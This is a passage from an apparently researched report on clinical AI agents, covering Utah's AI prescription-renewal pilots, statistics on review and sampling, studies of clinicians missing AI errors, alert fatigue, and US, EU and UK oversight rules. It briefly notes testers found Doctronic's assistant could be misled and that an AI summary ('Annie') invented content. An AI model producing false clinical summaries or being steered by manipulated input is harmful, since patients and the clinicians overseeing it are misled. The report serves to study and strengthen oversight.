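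Neither pilot covers controlled drugs, which federal law requires a prescriber to sign for personally. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) also lists injectables, ADHD drugs and painkillers among Doctronic's exclusions. Ibuprofen and naproxen are on the approved list, so "painkillers" presumably means opioids.

The state has since removed two drugs from Doctronic's list, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. They are butalbital, a barbiturate used for headaches, and flecainide, a heart drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms. The original list also includes the blood thinner apixaban, and ramipril and spironolactone, which can raise potassium levels. Doctors routinely renew these drugs, but a wrong renewal could put a patient in hospital.

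Nolla's AI can choose only from a short list of creams and gels, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne. Nolla's AI makes a new diagnosis, which is a bigger decision than Doctronic's AI makes, but the drugs it prescribes seldom do the serious harm that Doctronic's can.

### Approval, later review and sampling

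In both pilots, doctors start by approving every prescription and may end up looking at only a few.

| Doctor's check | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each prescription before the pharmacy gets it | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Reviews every decision afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Second stage, covering 500 patients |
| Reviews a sample | 5–10% of renewals each month | A weekly sample |

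If the AI renews apixaban for 90 days at the wrong dose, a doctor who has to approve the renewal first can stop the error before it reaches the pharmacy. Most people would understand "sign-off" to mean this kind of prior approval. It makes the patient wait and takes up a doctor's time, which the company has to provide.

If the doctor reviews the renewal the next day, the patient may already have taken two of the 180 tablets supplied. The doctor can still phone the patient and the pharmacy, which prevents most of the harm but would be too late for a severe reaction to the first dose. Nolla's doctors review decisions daily during this stage, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), whereas Doctronic's agreement sets no deadline for review.

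With a 5% sample, nobody checks 19 out of 20 wrong renewals, and a monthly review may catch the twentieth several weeks late. Sampling therefore does little for the patient who received the wrong dose, but it helps the company protect later patients by estimating how often the AI makes mistakes and finding faults that affect many people.

Refusals need checking as well, because a patient who runs out of a blood thinner may have a stroke. Doctronic must report how many refusals its doctors reviewed and how often they agreed with the AI.

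The state's FAQ describes stricter stages for pilots like Nolla's. At first, two independent doctors approve every prescription. The company can apply to move on only after the doctors and the AI have, "across hundreds of cases", agreed at least 95% of the time with no missed "hard stops" (such as the rule excluding pregnant patients). Weekly reviews follow, then a monthly sample of at least 10%. This may be a general model and not Nolla's exact terms, which matters because one doctor checking 100 patients is a much weaker test than two doctors checking several hundred.

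### What 100 cases without an error show

If 1 in 200 of the AI's prescriptions is wrong, the chance that all 100 in Nolla's first stage are right is (199/200)^100, or about 61%. The doctors checking them would more likely than not find no errors.

The same calculation for larger numbers gives:

| Cases reviewed | Errors expected | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 250 | 1.25 | 29% |
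| 500 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 1,250 | 6.25 | 0.2% |

These figures assume that the doctor recognises every error.

Finding no errors in the first 100 prescriptions is still useful evidence. If 1 in 20 prescriptions were wrong, the chance of seeing no errors would be only 0.6%, so this stage should expose a bad system. But the result is consistent with almost any error rate below about 3%, so it can't show whether the rate is 1 in 200 or 1 in 2,000. That seems an acceptable basis for moving to the next stage with acne creams if a doctor reviews every case the next day, but it would be a poor basis for letting AI renew blood thinners with doctors reviewing only a monthly sample.

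Doctronic's original threshold was also weak because its 250 cases were spread over 192 drugs, so doctors might have seen no renewals for some of them. Under Utah's revised rule, each group of medications moves to the next stage only after 250 prescriptions within that group, and the Office must still approve the move. This is a big improvement, although a rarely used drug could still advance with its group after very few checks.

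The pass marks are also fairly loose. A 95% agreement rate allows five disagreements in 100 cases. Utah set higher marks for Legion Health, which renews some psychiatric drugs. Legion needs more than 98% agreement in the first 250 cases and 99% in the next 1,000, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. An AI that was wrong once in 200 cases could pass all of these tests. Doctronic's agreement lists the agreement rate as a benchmark but gives no figure.

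Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in real cases. Some of the disagreements may not have been errors, since two dermatologists can reasonably choose different creams. But missing a pregnancy is an error, and an average could hide it, so the FAQ's separate requirement of no missed hard stops is sensible.

Sampling can also miss rare errors. If Doctronic renewed 2,000 prescriptions in a month and 10 were wrong, a 5% sample would miss all 10 about 60% of the time. If a software update suddenly made 100 of the 2,000 wrong, the sample would almost certainly include some.

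### Where the information comes from

A renewal can be correct only if the medication record is. Doctronic's AI obtains its information in four steps:

1. An outside company, probably CLEAR or ID.me, verifies the patient's identity.
2. The patient photographs an old prescription label or the pill bottle, and the AI reads the name, drug and dose.
3. The AI queries Surescripts, a network that carries electronic prescriptions and medication histories, for a more recent prescription.
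4. The patient answers questions about side effects, allergies, other drugs, recent illness and whether the drug is working.

If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a doctor licensed in Utah. The AI must also refer cases that are too complex, contain conflicting information or suggest that the drug may be causing harm. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to one of the company's doctors.

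The Surescripts query is a valuable check because the patient doesn't supply the answer. But a prescription history can be out of date too. Suppose the GP with the potassium result of 6.8 phoned the patient and told them to stop taking ramipril for now. The label and the prescription history might both still show a valid prescription, and only the patient's answers would reveal the change. The AI is supposed to ask whether the patient has had the blood tests the drug requires, but the agreement describes no way for it to get the results from a laboratory.

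Conflicting information triggers a referral, but information can be false without conflicting. A patient wrongly diagnosed with diabetes because of a faulty analyser might have a genuine bottle of metformin and a matching prescription history, and sincerely believe they have diabetes. The AI would probably renew the prescription. A doctor who saw only the same information would probably approve the renewal, which would count as agreement in the pilot.

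The renewal would then appear in the patient's medication history under a Doctronic doctor's name. Another clinic's software could treat it as evidence that a doctor had recently reviewed the treatment, even though in the later stages a doctor may not have looked at it.

Nolla's AI uses structured clinical data and photographs of the patient's face. It depends much less on other providers' records, so a false referral letter or laboratory result is less likely to mislead it. The patient is a good source for some of this information, such as whether they are pregnant, but may not know or may not want to say.

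### Early results and legal responsibility

About three months after Doctronic's launch, no one had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Reported disagreements between the AI and the doctors carried a risk no higher than "minor-to-moderate". This is reassuring about the pilot as a whole but is weak evidence about the AI alone, because a clinician was still authorising every prescription. The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, though it had heard from people who valued the round-the-clock service and the choice of languages.

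Outside testers reported that Doctronic's assistant could be misled, and the Office replied that the pilot's safeguards greatly limit the chance of harm to typical users.

Before the pilot, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases and its main diagnosis matched in 81%. Doctronic's chief executive co-wrote the study. Urgent care is also a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for another three months.

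Patients in both pilots can sue if the AI harms them. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to exclude liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. According to the FAQ, companies must insure themselves against such claims or set aside their own money to cover them. A serious incident in a pilot like Nolla's must be reported to the state within 24 hours, and doctors then go back to approving every prescription.

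A licensed doctor's name appears on each prescription, even when the AI made the decision. A commentator told Drug Topics (2026) that Doctronic had accepted that it and its doctors were liable for problems the AI caused. But Doctronic's agreement protects those doctors from some disciplinary action by the state if they were only the named prescriber and had no direct contact with the patient. This protection is hard to reconcile with the FAQ's statement that the licensing standards for responsible clinicians are "untouched". It may be fair to a doctor who never saw the case, but it makes the name on the prescription less reassuring to a pharmacist.

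### Objections from doctors and lawyers

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's pilot on 20 April. It said it had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. It also objected on medical grounds that a renewal is a chance to reassess the patient, adjust the dose and look for side effects, and that without this people may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Doctronic had argued in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. Both descriptions are probably accurate, and an AI that asks all its questions may be more thorough than a doctor working through a list of renewals at the end of the day.

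State officials refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), they wrote that the pilot was already operating safely because medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. They also said that reviews in the second stage would come soon after each prescription. This response was convincing for the stage the pilot had reached, but less so for the later stages, when the AI would decide before a doctor's review or without one.

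John Whyte of the American Medical Association also warned of serious risks to patients and doctors if AI worked without physician input, according to techdatorom's *Utah becomes first state to pilot AI for prescription renewals*. TechRepublic reports that an analysis in JAMA Health Forum found meaningful safeguards in Doctronic's pilot but limited pre-launch evidence and unresolved questions about accountability.

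Neither state nor federal law technically allows AI to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in Utah's renewals. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own rules, and asked whether Nolla's AI is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission. Utah says its pilots do not interfere with the FDA's authority, but that does not answer her question.

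The state has since given the Medical Licensing Board a larger role. A working group of the Board now meets regularly with the Office to discuss proposals, and Nolla worked with the Board before launching. The Board's worry about outdated treatment will be harder to resolve, because a doctor who agrees with a renewal from the patient's answers can't tell what an examination would have found. Utah plans to measure most outcomes in the later phases, when doctors will no longer approve each renewal in advance.

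## Whether a clinician's check catches the error

The calculations for Utah's pilots assumed that the doctor checking a prescription would catch every error. In a 2025 simulation, doctors missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts that an AI had supposedly prepared.

### Twenty doctors and four faulty drafts

Biro and colleagues published the simulation in npj Digital Medicine in April 2025. They gave 20 primary-care doctors from the Baltimore–Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and send. Four of the drafts contained errors. The doctors missed 66.6% of these on average, according to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. At least 13 doctors missed each faulty draft, and only one addressed all four.

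Epocrates reports that the doctors sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited. That is at most nine doctors per draft, so at least four others must have edited each draft and left the error in. A hospital that treats edited drafts as checked would have counted those edited but still faulty drafts as safe.

Afterwards, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy. The study was small, and the doctors may have been less careful than usual because no real patient was waiting for an answer. They also had the patient's own message in front of them. A reviewer who sees only a summary of a hospital letter has less to check against.

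Clinicians seem choosier in real use. At a large New York health system, 75 health professionals used only 19.4% of the AI drafts they received, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used software to count errors and found 0.27 per draft in the ones clinicians used, compared with 0.69 before clinicians chose which to use. But subtle errors of clinical reasoning, such as not telling a patient when to seek urgent help, made up a larger share of the errors in the used drafts. Clinicians apparently reject clumsy drafts more reliably than well-written ones with a clinical mistake.

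### Doctors given wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Researchers measure it by knowingly giving clinicians wrong advice.

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians in nine US states to treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI, but only 50% of the time when they saw a wrong AI prediction. The drop was 10 percentage points for doctors and 18 for nurse practitioners and physician assistants, though the study was too small to compare the groups reliably.

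Training doctors to evaluate AI output critically does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course that included such training. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the suggestions for three cases. Those doctors scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others, and their first-choice diagnosis was correct 18.3 percentage points less often. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that about 70% of participants chose to look at the suggestions.

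The comparison group in that trial received correct suggestions, so part of the gap comes from the misled doctors not getting that help. Unlike the study by Jabbour and colleagues, the trial can't show that the misled doctors did worse than they would have alone.

Experience gives clinicians some protection against being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. When later suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers.

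*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that doctors can catch an AI's errors. In the study, 228 critical care doctors chose how much fluid and blood-pressure medication to give in difficult sepsis cases. The AI's advice was often poor. Always following it would have led to the best choice in 31.8% of decisions, but the doctors who saw it made the best choice in 56.3%. Doctors without AI made the best choice in 47.1%, and the difference between doctors with and without AI could be due to chance.

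When a recommendation was bad, many doctors chose a treatment close to it, such as a slightly different dose, and this was often better. Some said the advice made them think harder about the patient. An agent's output may leave less room for this kind of adjustment, because a letter's summary either mentions the new leg weakness or leaves it out. The sepsis doctors could also see the whole case and spent a median of 106 seconds on each decision.

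The harm from automation bias also depends on how often the AI is wrong. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI help, and the AI was wrong in 120 of them. It led them to abandon a correct diagnosis for its wrong one only 12 times, while 477 diagnoses went from wrong to right. A hospital could reasonably accept that tradeoff, but it would first need to know its own agent's error rate, and a rate measured on pathology slides is weak evidence of the rate on faxed referrals.

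*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) found a similar mix of benefit and risk among 13 Spanish family doctors. With AI, the doctors had the right diagnosis in their top three in 74.6% of consultations, up from 62.3% without it. When the AI was wrong, their first diagnosis matched its mistake 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% when they could not see its suggestion. The second difference was not statistically significant. One of the three researchers works for the company that makes the software.

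### Why reviewers miss errors

Clinicians can doubt an AI recommendation and still accept it. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, tested 68 health workers, mostly nurses. The participants reported less trust in wrong recommendations than in right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. They did so even though more than half of the advice was wrong and they learned after each case whether the advice was correct. They also rejected 16% of the correct recommendations.

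A reviewer may notice the right finding and still take the wrong action. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested trainees in breast imaging. Of those who put a scan in the correct category despite a wrong AI estimate, 19.4% still changed the patient's management to follow the AI. Sign-off also failed in London, where a distracted member of staff spotted the mistake in Annie's false summary but still saved it.

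The number of messages leaves clinicians little time to question each one. Primary-care doctors typically spend an hour and a half a day on about 150 inbox messages, according to *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages*. That averages 36 seconds per message, which is hardly enough to compare a summary with a four-page hospital letter.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify. This is a particular problem when a summary omits something, because a reviewer can find the omission only by opening the letter.

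Review works much better when the reviewer knows what the document should say. *For the record* cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions are still hard to spot, according to the same paper. Staff checking another provider's letter are at a disadvantage because they were not at the consultation.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) report in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that people are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it rarely appears, and that this affects trained radiologists and airport security staff. In Biro's study, more than one in five of the drafts given to doctors contained an error. A good agent would make far fewer errors, so a reviewer might catch a smaller share of them.

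### Alerts that doctors dismiss

Clinicians often dismiss warnings when software shows them too many, as happens with medication alerts. When a doctor prescribes two drugs that may interact, the EHR displays a warning, which the doctor can usually override with a click. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, combined the available studies and found that clinicians overrode 79.8% of these alerts. An earlier analysis, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), put the figure at 90%.

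Many overrides are correct, because the patient may have taken both drugs safely for years. The share that researchers judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90% between studies, so the override rate is a better measure of habit than of harm. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* explains that after enough false alarms, doctors override alerts automatically and miss the true ones. Although overriding an alert means ignoring the machine and approving a draft means following it, a doctor can do either without reading the alert or the draft.

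Hospitals can get doctors to pay more attention to alerts by demanding their attention less often. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital that sorted its alerts into three levels. Mandatory alerts, which made up fewer than 3% of the total, stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, while warnings stopped 54.2% and reminders 1%. Some of the difference is presumably because mandatory alerts are harder to bypass, whatever the doctor thinks of them.

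Firm stops have a drawback too. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* found that most alerts improved prescribing, but one that nearly blocked doctors from combining warfarin with a common antibiotic delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately.

### What helps a reviewer notice

Researchers have barely tested whether showing the source beside the draft helps people catch errors, although it is an obvious improvement. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), doctors reviewed AI-written reports next to charts of the patient's data. They said this made each part easier to verify, but their review time did not fall, because they still had to check everything. That may disappoint a clinic that buys an agent to save time, but it suggests that the doctors were actually checking.

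Another proposal is to have clinicians form their own judgement before they see the AI's. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that, in a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, using AI as either a first or a second opinion improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but clinicians working with the AI were not clearly better than the AI alone. This doesn't settle whether an independent judgement protects against wrong advice, since average accuracy can rise even if doctors get worse at catching mistakes. The clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues read each case before they saw the predictions, and wrong predictions still misled them. They did not have to commit to an answer first, and doing so might have made a difference.

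Less directive advice did not help in the sepsis experiment. Sivaraman and colleagues also tried giving doctors several options or a list of treatments to avoid, hoping to make them think for themselves. Doctors who saw the list made the best choice in 42.9% of decisions, significantly fewer than those who saw a single recommendation.

An agent could also defer to a person when it is likely to be wrong. Jabbour and colleagues tested this by hiding the model's wrong predictions and telling clinicians that the model had deferred to them. Accuracy recovered only partly, to 55%. Clinicians failed to give a needed treatment 42% of the time, compared with 31% without AI, perhaps because they took the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. Referral software that passes difficult cases to staff should therefore show them what to check.

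There is better evidence for comparing a result with the patient's earlier ones, at least for catching samples labelled with the wrong patient's name. About 1 blood sample in 1,000 comes from someone other than the person on the label, according to *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors*. Software that compared several test results with the patient's previous ones scored 0.97 at detecting simulated mix-ups, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Clinlabomics* reports that this was far better than checking a single test for a sudden change. In another experiment, software scored 0.79 and the best laboratory experts scored 0.73, according to *Machine Learning for Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control (PBRTQC)*.

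Even good software would raise many false alarms about such a rare error. If it caught 90% of mix-ups and wrongly flagged 5% of correct samples, only about 1 flag in 56 would be a real mix-up. A reviewer who had to investigate every flag would soon start ignoring them, as clinicians often do with drug alerts, so a laboratory would need to set a high threshold for flagging or automate the next step, such as a repeat test.

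Airports keep security staff alert by projecting images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags and telling the screener afterwards that the weapon was not real. Becker and colleagues tested the idea with students who searched for a letter T among Ls. Adding targets and giving feedback on them helped the students find more of the rare real ones, but mainly when the added targets resembled the real ones. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that fake targets in a simulated breast-screening task raised detection but almost tripled false alarms.

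A clinic could use the same method by putting a few fictitious letters with known errors into the review queue, provided the software removed them before anything reached a patient's record. The errors would have to match the kinds the agent makes, including omissions. This would measure how many errors reviewers miss, whether or not it made them more vigilant. If they missed 20 of 30, the true miss rate would probably lie between about 50% and 80%, so a small clinic would need months of tests to get a precise figure.

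A warning alone achieves less. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, an experiment outside medicine, people who had been told that the AI could make mistakes still got 32% of the items on which it misled them wrong, compared with 35% for people who had not been warned.

A second AI could review the first, but its results depend heavily on its setup. When Fox and colleagues used AI models to check scribes' notes for errors, changing only the instructions raised the share of suspected errors that a model confirmed from 9.3% to 79%.

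### An illustrative week of 1,000 letters

Suppose an agent processes 1,000 letters a week and makes a serious error in 10 of them. If reviewers check every letter and miss 66.6% of the errors, as in the simulation, about 6.7 errors get through each week, or nearly 350 a year. The check is still worth having, because all 10 would get through without it.

At one minute a letter, this review takes almost 17 hours a week. In the same time, the clinic could instead give the riskiest 100 letters ten minutes each, with the original document open. Suppose, for illustration, that this closer review misses only 20% of the errors in those letters. The number caught then depends on how many of the 10 errors are among those 100 letters.

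| Errors among the riskiest 100 letters | Errors that pass if nobody checks the other 900 | Errors that pass if the other 900 still get the ordinary check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (sorting no better than chance) | 9.2 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| 8 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

With the same staff time, close review of a tenth catches more errors than a quick look at everything only if that tenth contains more than about four of the ten errors. Doing both always catches more, but it takes almost twice as long. Close review also has to catch a larger share of the errors it covers than the quick look does. If close reviewers still missed two thirds of them, and nobody checked the rest, 7.3 errors would pass even if the reviewed tenth contained eight of the ten, which is worse than the original arrangement.

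Good sorting should also keep reviewers more alert, because they would be checking a pile in which 5% or 8% of letters contain an error, rather than 1%. But if the agent does the sorting, it can misread a dangerous letter and put it in the safe pile.

### How often people miss results now

Clinicians and clerks also miss things when no AI is involved. In *Medical Home Implementation and Follow-Up of Cancer-Related Abnormal Test Results*, Rajan, Sarvepalli and colleagues (2024) examined abnormal results that could indicate cancer at the VA's hospitals and clinics between 2006 and 2019. On average, a facility potentially failed to follow up in time on 24.7% of abnormal liver cancer blood tests and 56% of blood tests showing iron-deficiency anaemia, which can be a sign of bowel cancer.

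Software identified these cases from the records, and earlier checks had found its flags correct 56–82% of the time, so the true rates are probably lower. Even the lowest combination of these figures, though, means that about one abnormal result in seven lacked timely follow-up. The VA had spent roughly $2 billion reorganising primary care into coordinated teams, but for most of the tests this improved follow-up only in the short term.

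Estimates of how often abnormal results are not followed up vary widely with the setting and the definition of follow-up. *Factors influencing digital review of pathology test results in an inpatient setting* cites failure rates from 6.8% of abnormal result alerts in one study to 62% of abnormal glucose screening tests in another. In *Delayed or failure to follow-up abnormal breast cancer screening mammograms*, the share of abnormal mammograms without follow-up within three months ranged from 7.2% to 33%.

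Test results are often missed when a patient moves between teams. *Variation in the Management of Test Results after Hospital Discharge* reports that about 40% of patients leave hospital with at least one result pending. It describes a child whose discharging team did not know that a urine culture was pending. The culture showed an infection, nobody acted on it, and the child returned days later needing intensive care. *Communicating blood test results in primary care* found that staff and patients in general practice are often unsure whose job it is to follow up a blood test.

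An agent could help a lot with this kind of failure, because it can open every result on the day it arrives and track those still pending. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 letters in the example contain a request, and the clinic would otherwise forget a quarter of those requests. An agent that handled all 50 would prevent about 12 forgotten requests a week, more than the 6.7 errors that its reviewers miss. The quarter comes from studies of test results, and the rate for letters may be quite different, so a clinic should measure its own rate before installing an agent.

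Counting failures also treats them as equal, although some are easier to discover later than others. An unopened result stays in an inbox, where a colleague may still find it. If an agent misreads the result and marks it as done, it disappears from the list of results to review.

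## Which actions should wait for a clinician

The harm from a false or misread document depends on the agent's next action and who can still stop it. The table compares the main public cases.

| Case | What failed | What followed, or could have | Who could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered blood results in the 2018 demonstration | Integrity | Insulin or potassium for a healthy person (test network only) | Staff at the bedside, or a doctor who telephoned the laboratory |
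| False sender names in German KIM mail | Origin | A practice could have acted on an impostor's letter | The mail operator, the receiving software, or a call to the supposed sender |
| Requests on US record networks | Authority, as GuardDog admitted; allegedly also origin and accuracy | Release of patients' records, some of them passed to law firms | The intermediary that connected the company |
| False vaccination entries by doctors and nurses | Accuracy | Certificates for unvaccinated adults, and children without protection | Health authorities, by looking into unusual totals |
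| False entries through other people's logins | Origin and accuracy | Allegedly over 110,000 false passes in one French case | The register's operator, by requiring a second login factor |
| Faulty diabetes analyser | Accuracy | Wrong diagnoses, and metformin for some patients | The manufacturer or laboratories, by comparing results across many patients |
| Wrong drug identifiers at the VA | Integrity | Missing or misleading drug warnings | Oracle and the VA, by testing the transferred data |
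| Annie's invented summary | Accuracy | A needless invitation to eye screening | The staff member who noticed the error but saved the wrong version |
| AI scribe that dropped the word "null" | Accuracy | A false report of nerve damage | A clinician who compared the text with the original result |

The receiving software accepted most of these items because they had the right form and came through the right channel. When someone found an error, the evidence usually came from elsewhere, such as a blood test or a pattern across thousands of patients. The Annie case was the only one in which a reviewer caught the false statement in the document itself, and the statement still reached the record.

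A clinician who read only the incoming message would therefore have let most of these errors through. Even a careful doctor, for example, would take an HbA1c of 49 as a sign of diabetes. Sign-off is more useful when an agent misreads an accurate letter, or when a believable message doesn't fit a patient the clinician knows.

None of the cases involves an agent that carried out an instruction the sender had no right to give. Agents with enough freedom to do so are new, so the lack of cases is weak evidence of how often it will happen.

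The cases also differ in whether anyone could repair the damage. Staff can delete a false diabetes code on the day they notice it, although copies may survive elsewhere. A child who missed a measles vaccine can have it later, but may catch measles before then. GuardDog must delete the records it took, but the law firms will still know what they have already read.

### Who must sign an order in an American hospital

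The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) sets rules on signatures for hospitals that take part in Medicare. The person responsible for providing or evaluating a service must authenticate the entry about it in the patient's record. The practitioner who gives an order, or another practitioner responsible for the patient, must authenticate the order "promptly".

A doctor can give an order by telephone and sign it after a nurse has carried it out. The US federal government used to require a signature on such orders within 48 hours, but in 2012 it left the time limit to state law, according to the rule published on GovInfo. Only legally authorized staff may take down a spoken order, according to *Signature Requirement Questions and Answers*, a page from the Medicare contractor Noridian.

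With a telephone order, the doctor decides before the nurse acts and signs later. If an agent placed an order and a doctor signed it the next day, the signature might be the first sign that any practitioner had thought about it. It would therefore be much weaker evidence of a clinical decision than a late signature on a telephone order.

Standing orders are a closer model for agents. They let nurses start a defined treatment when a patient meets set conditions, without asking a doctor each time. The hospital's medical, nursing and pharmacy staff must approve the order in advance and base it on nationally recognised guidelines. According to the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations, the hospital must also keep reviewing whether the order is useful and safe, and a practitioner must promptly authenticate each use. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, has said the timing of this paperwork should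 not hinder an effective emergency response.

A hospital could write a standing order for an agent to request a repeat potassium test after a high result. Clinicians would then have made the decision in advance for a group of patients. But the government wrote the rules on standing orders with staff in mind, so a hospital would need to check whether its state lets software start an order.

CMS guidance also requires hospitals to have each author take a specific action to verify that an entry is theirs and is accurate, which is hard to reconcile with a button that approves 40 drafts at once. Once a hospital starts processing an order from outside, it is responsible for recording the date and time of its actions, so an agent that acts on a faxed order would have to record when it did so.

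The controlled-drug rule is stricter than any of this, because the prescriber has to sign before the pharmacy receives the prescription.

### European law on human oversight

The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI, but it will not require a person to approve each action. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, suppliers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, override or reverse an output, and stop the system safely.

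The Act requires approval of individual decisions in one area: when AI identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers set no similar rule for prescriptions. Their general approach suits a booking, which staff can reverse, better than a drug that a patient has already swallowed.

The European Union's duties for high-risk AI systems do not apply to medical AI yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them. According to the law firm Cooley, they now start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, and on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring and education.

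The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that most AI medical devices will count as high-risk because they need an outside assessment, but some Class I devices that manufacturers certify themselves may not. A referral agent sold as scheduling software may not be a medical device, and Article 14 would then probably not cover it. The Commission has also proposed regulating medical AI mainly through the device rules, so these duties could change again before 2028.

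### What regulators and doctors' organisations advise

American law exempts software for clinicians from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or similar signals. It must work from medical information, support or provide recommendations to a health professional, and let that person independently review the basis for them. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets these criteria, but it is only advice about how the agency will apply the statute, which is binding.

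Under that interpretation, software that issues a specific directive falls outside the exemption. But the FDA does not plan to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. An agent that places an order itself would presumably also fall outside the exemption, because it gives the clinician no recommendation to consider.

Software for urgent decisions is also outside the exemption, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation. The FDA adds that automation bias gets worse when people have to act quickly. Its argument applies just as well to a reviewer who has less than a minute for each referral letter, even though most of these letters are not urgent in this sense.

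The FDA recommends that software alert the clinician to missing, corrupted or unexpected data. This would be useful for faxes. If the agent flagged one line of a referral as unreadable, a nurse would have a reason to open the page and might find that the line mentions new leg weakness.

The guidance is also relevant to whether Nolla's acne service is a medical device, the question Sara Gerke raised about Utah's pilot. The FDA considers software that makes recommendations to patients a device, and software that analyses photographs for a medical purpose does not qualify for the exemption. Nolla's AI appears to do both, though the FDA may not enforce the rules against it.

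The UK regulator, the MHRA, draws a similar line in its guidance on voice tools. Software does not become a medical device by arranging what was said into lists of problems, medicines or orders for a clinician to confirm, but an agent that orders tests without confirmation is a medical device. The MHRA also treats warnings as the weakest way to reduce risk, and expects manufacturers to change the design or add other protections first. A notice telling staff to check everything would therefore be a poor substitute for removing the agent's ability to prescribe.

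In a letter to hospital boards, NHS England and the MHRA ask them to review any new function that might turn a product into a medical device, and to secure contractual rights to audit it, including when the supplier updates the AI model. This is sensible because staff who learned to trust one version may not notice that the next makes different mistakes. Suppliers no longer need Class I registration to join the NHS list of voice tools, as the Royal College of Physicians has pointed out, so hospitals have to do more of this checking themselves.

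The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, says that in June 2026 its delegates adopted the principle that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker. Henry reports in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* that the delegates also told the AMA to campaign for laws on autonomous and semiautonomous tools, including ones that prescribe. The laws would require these tools to work "at the direction of the treating physician" and to have auditable data on their safety and efficacy.

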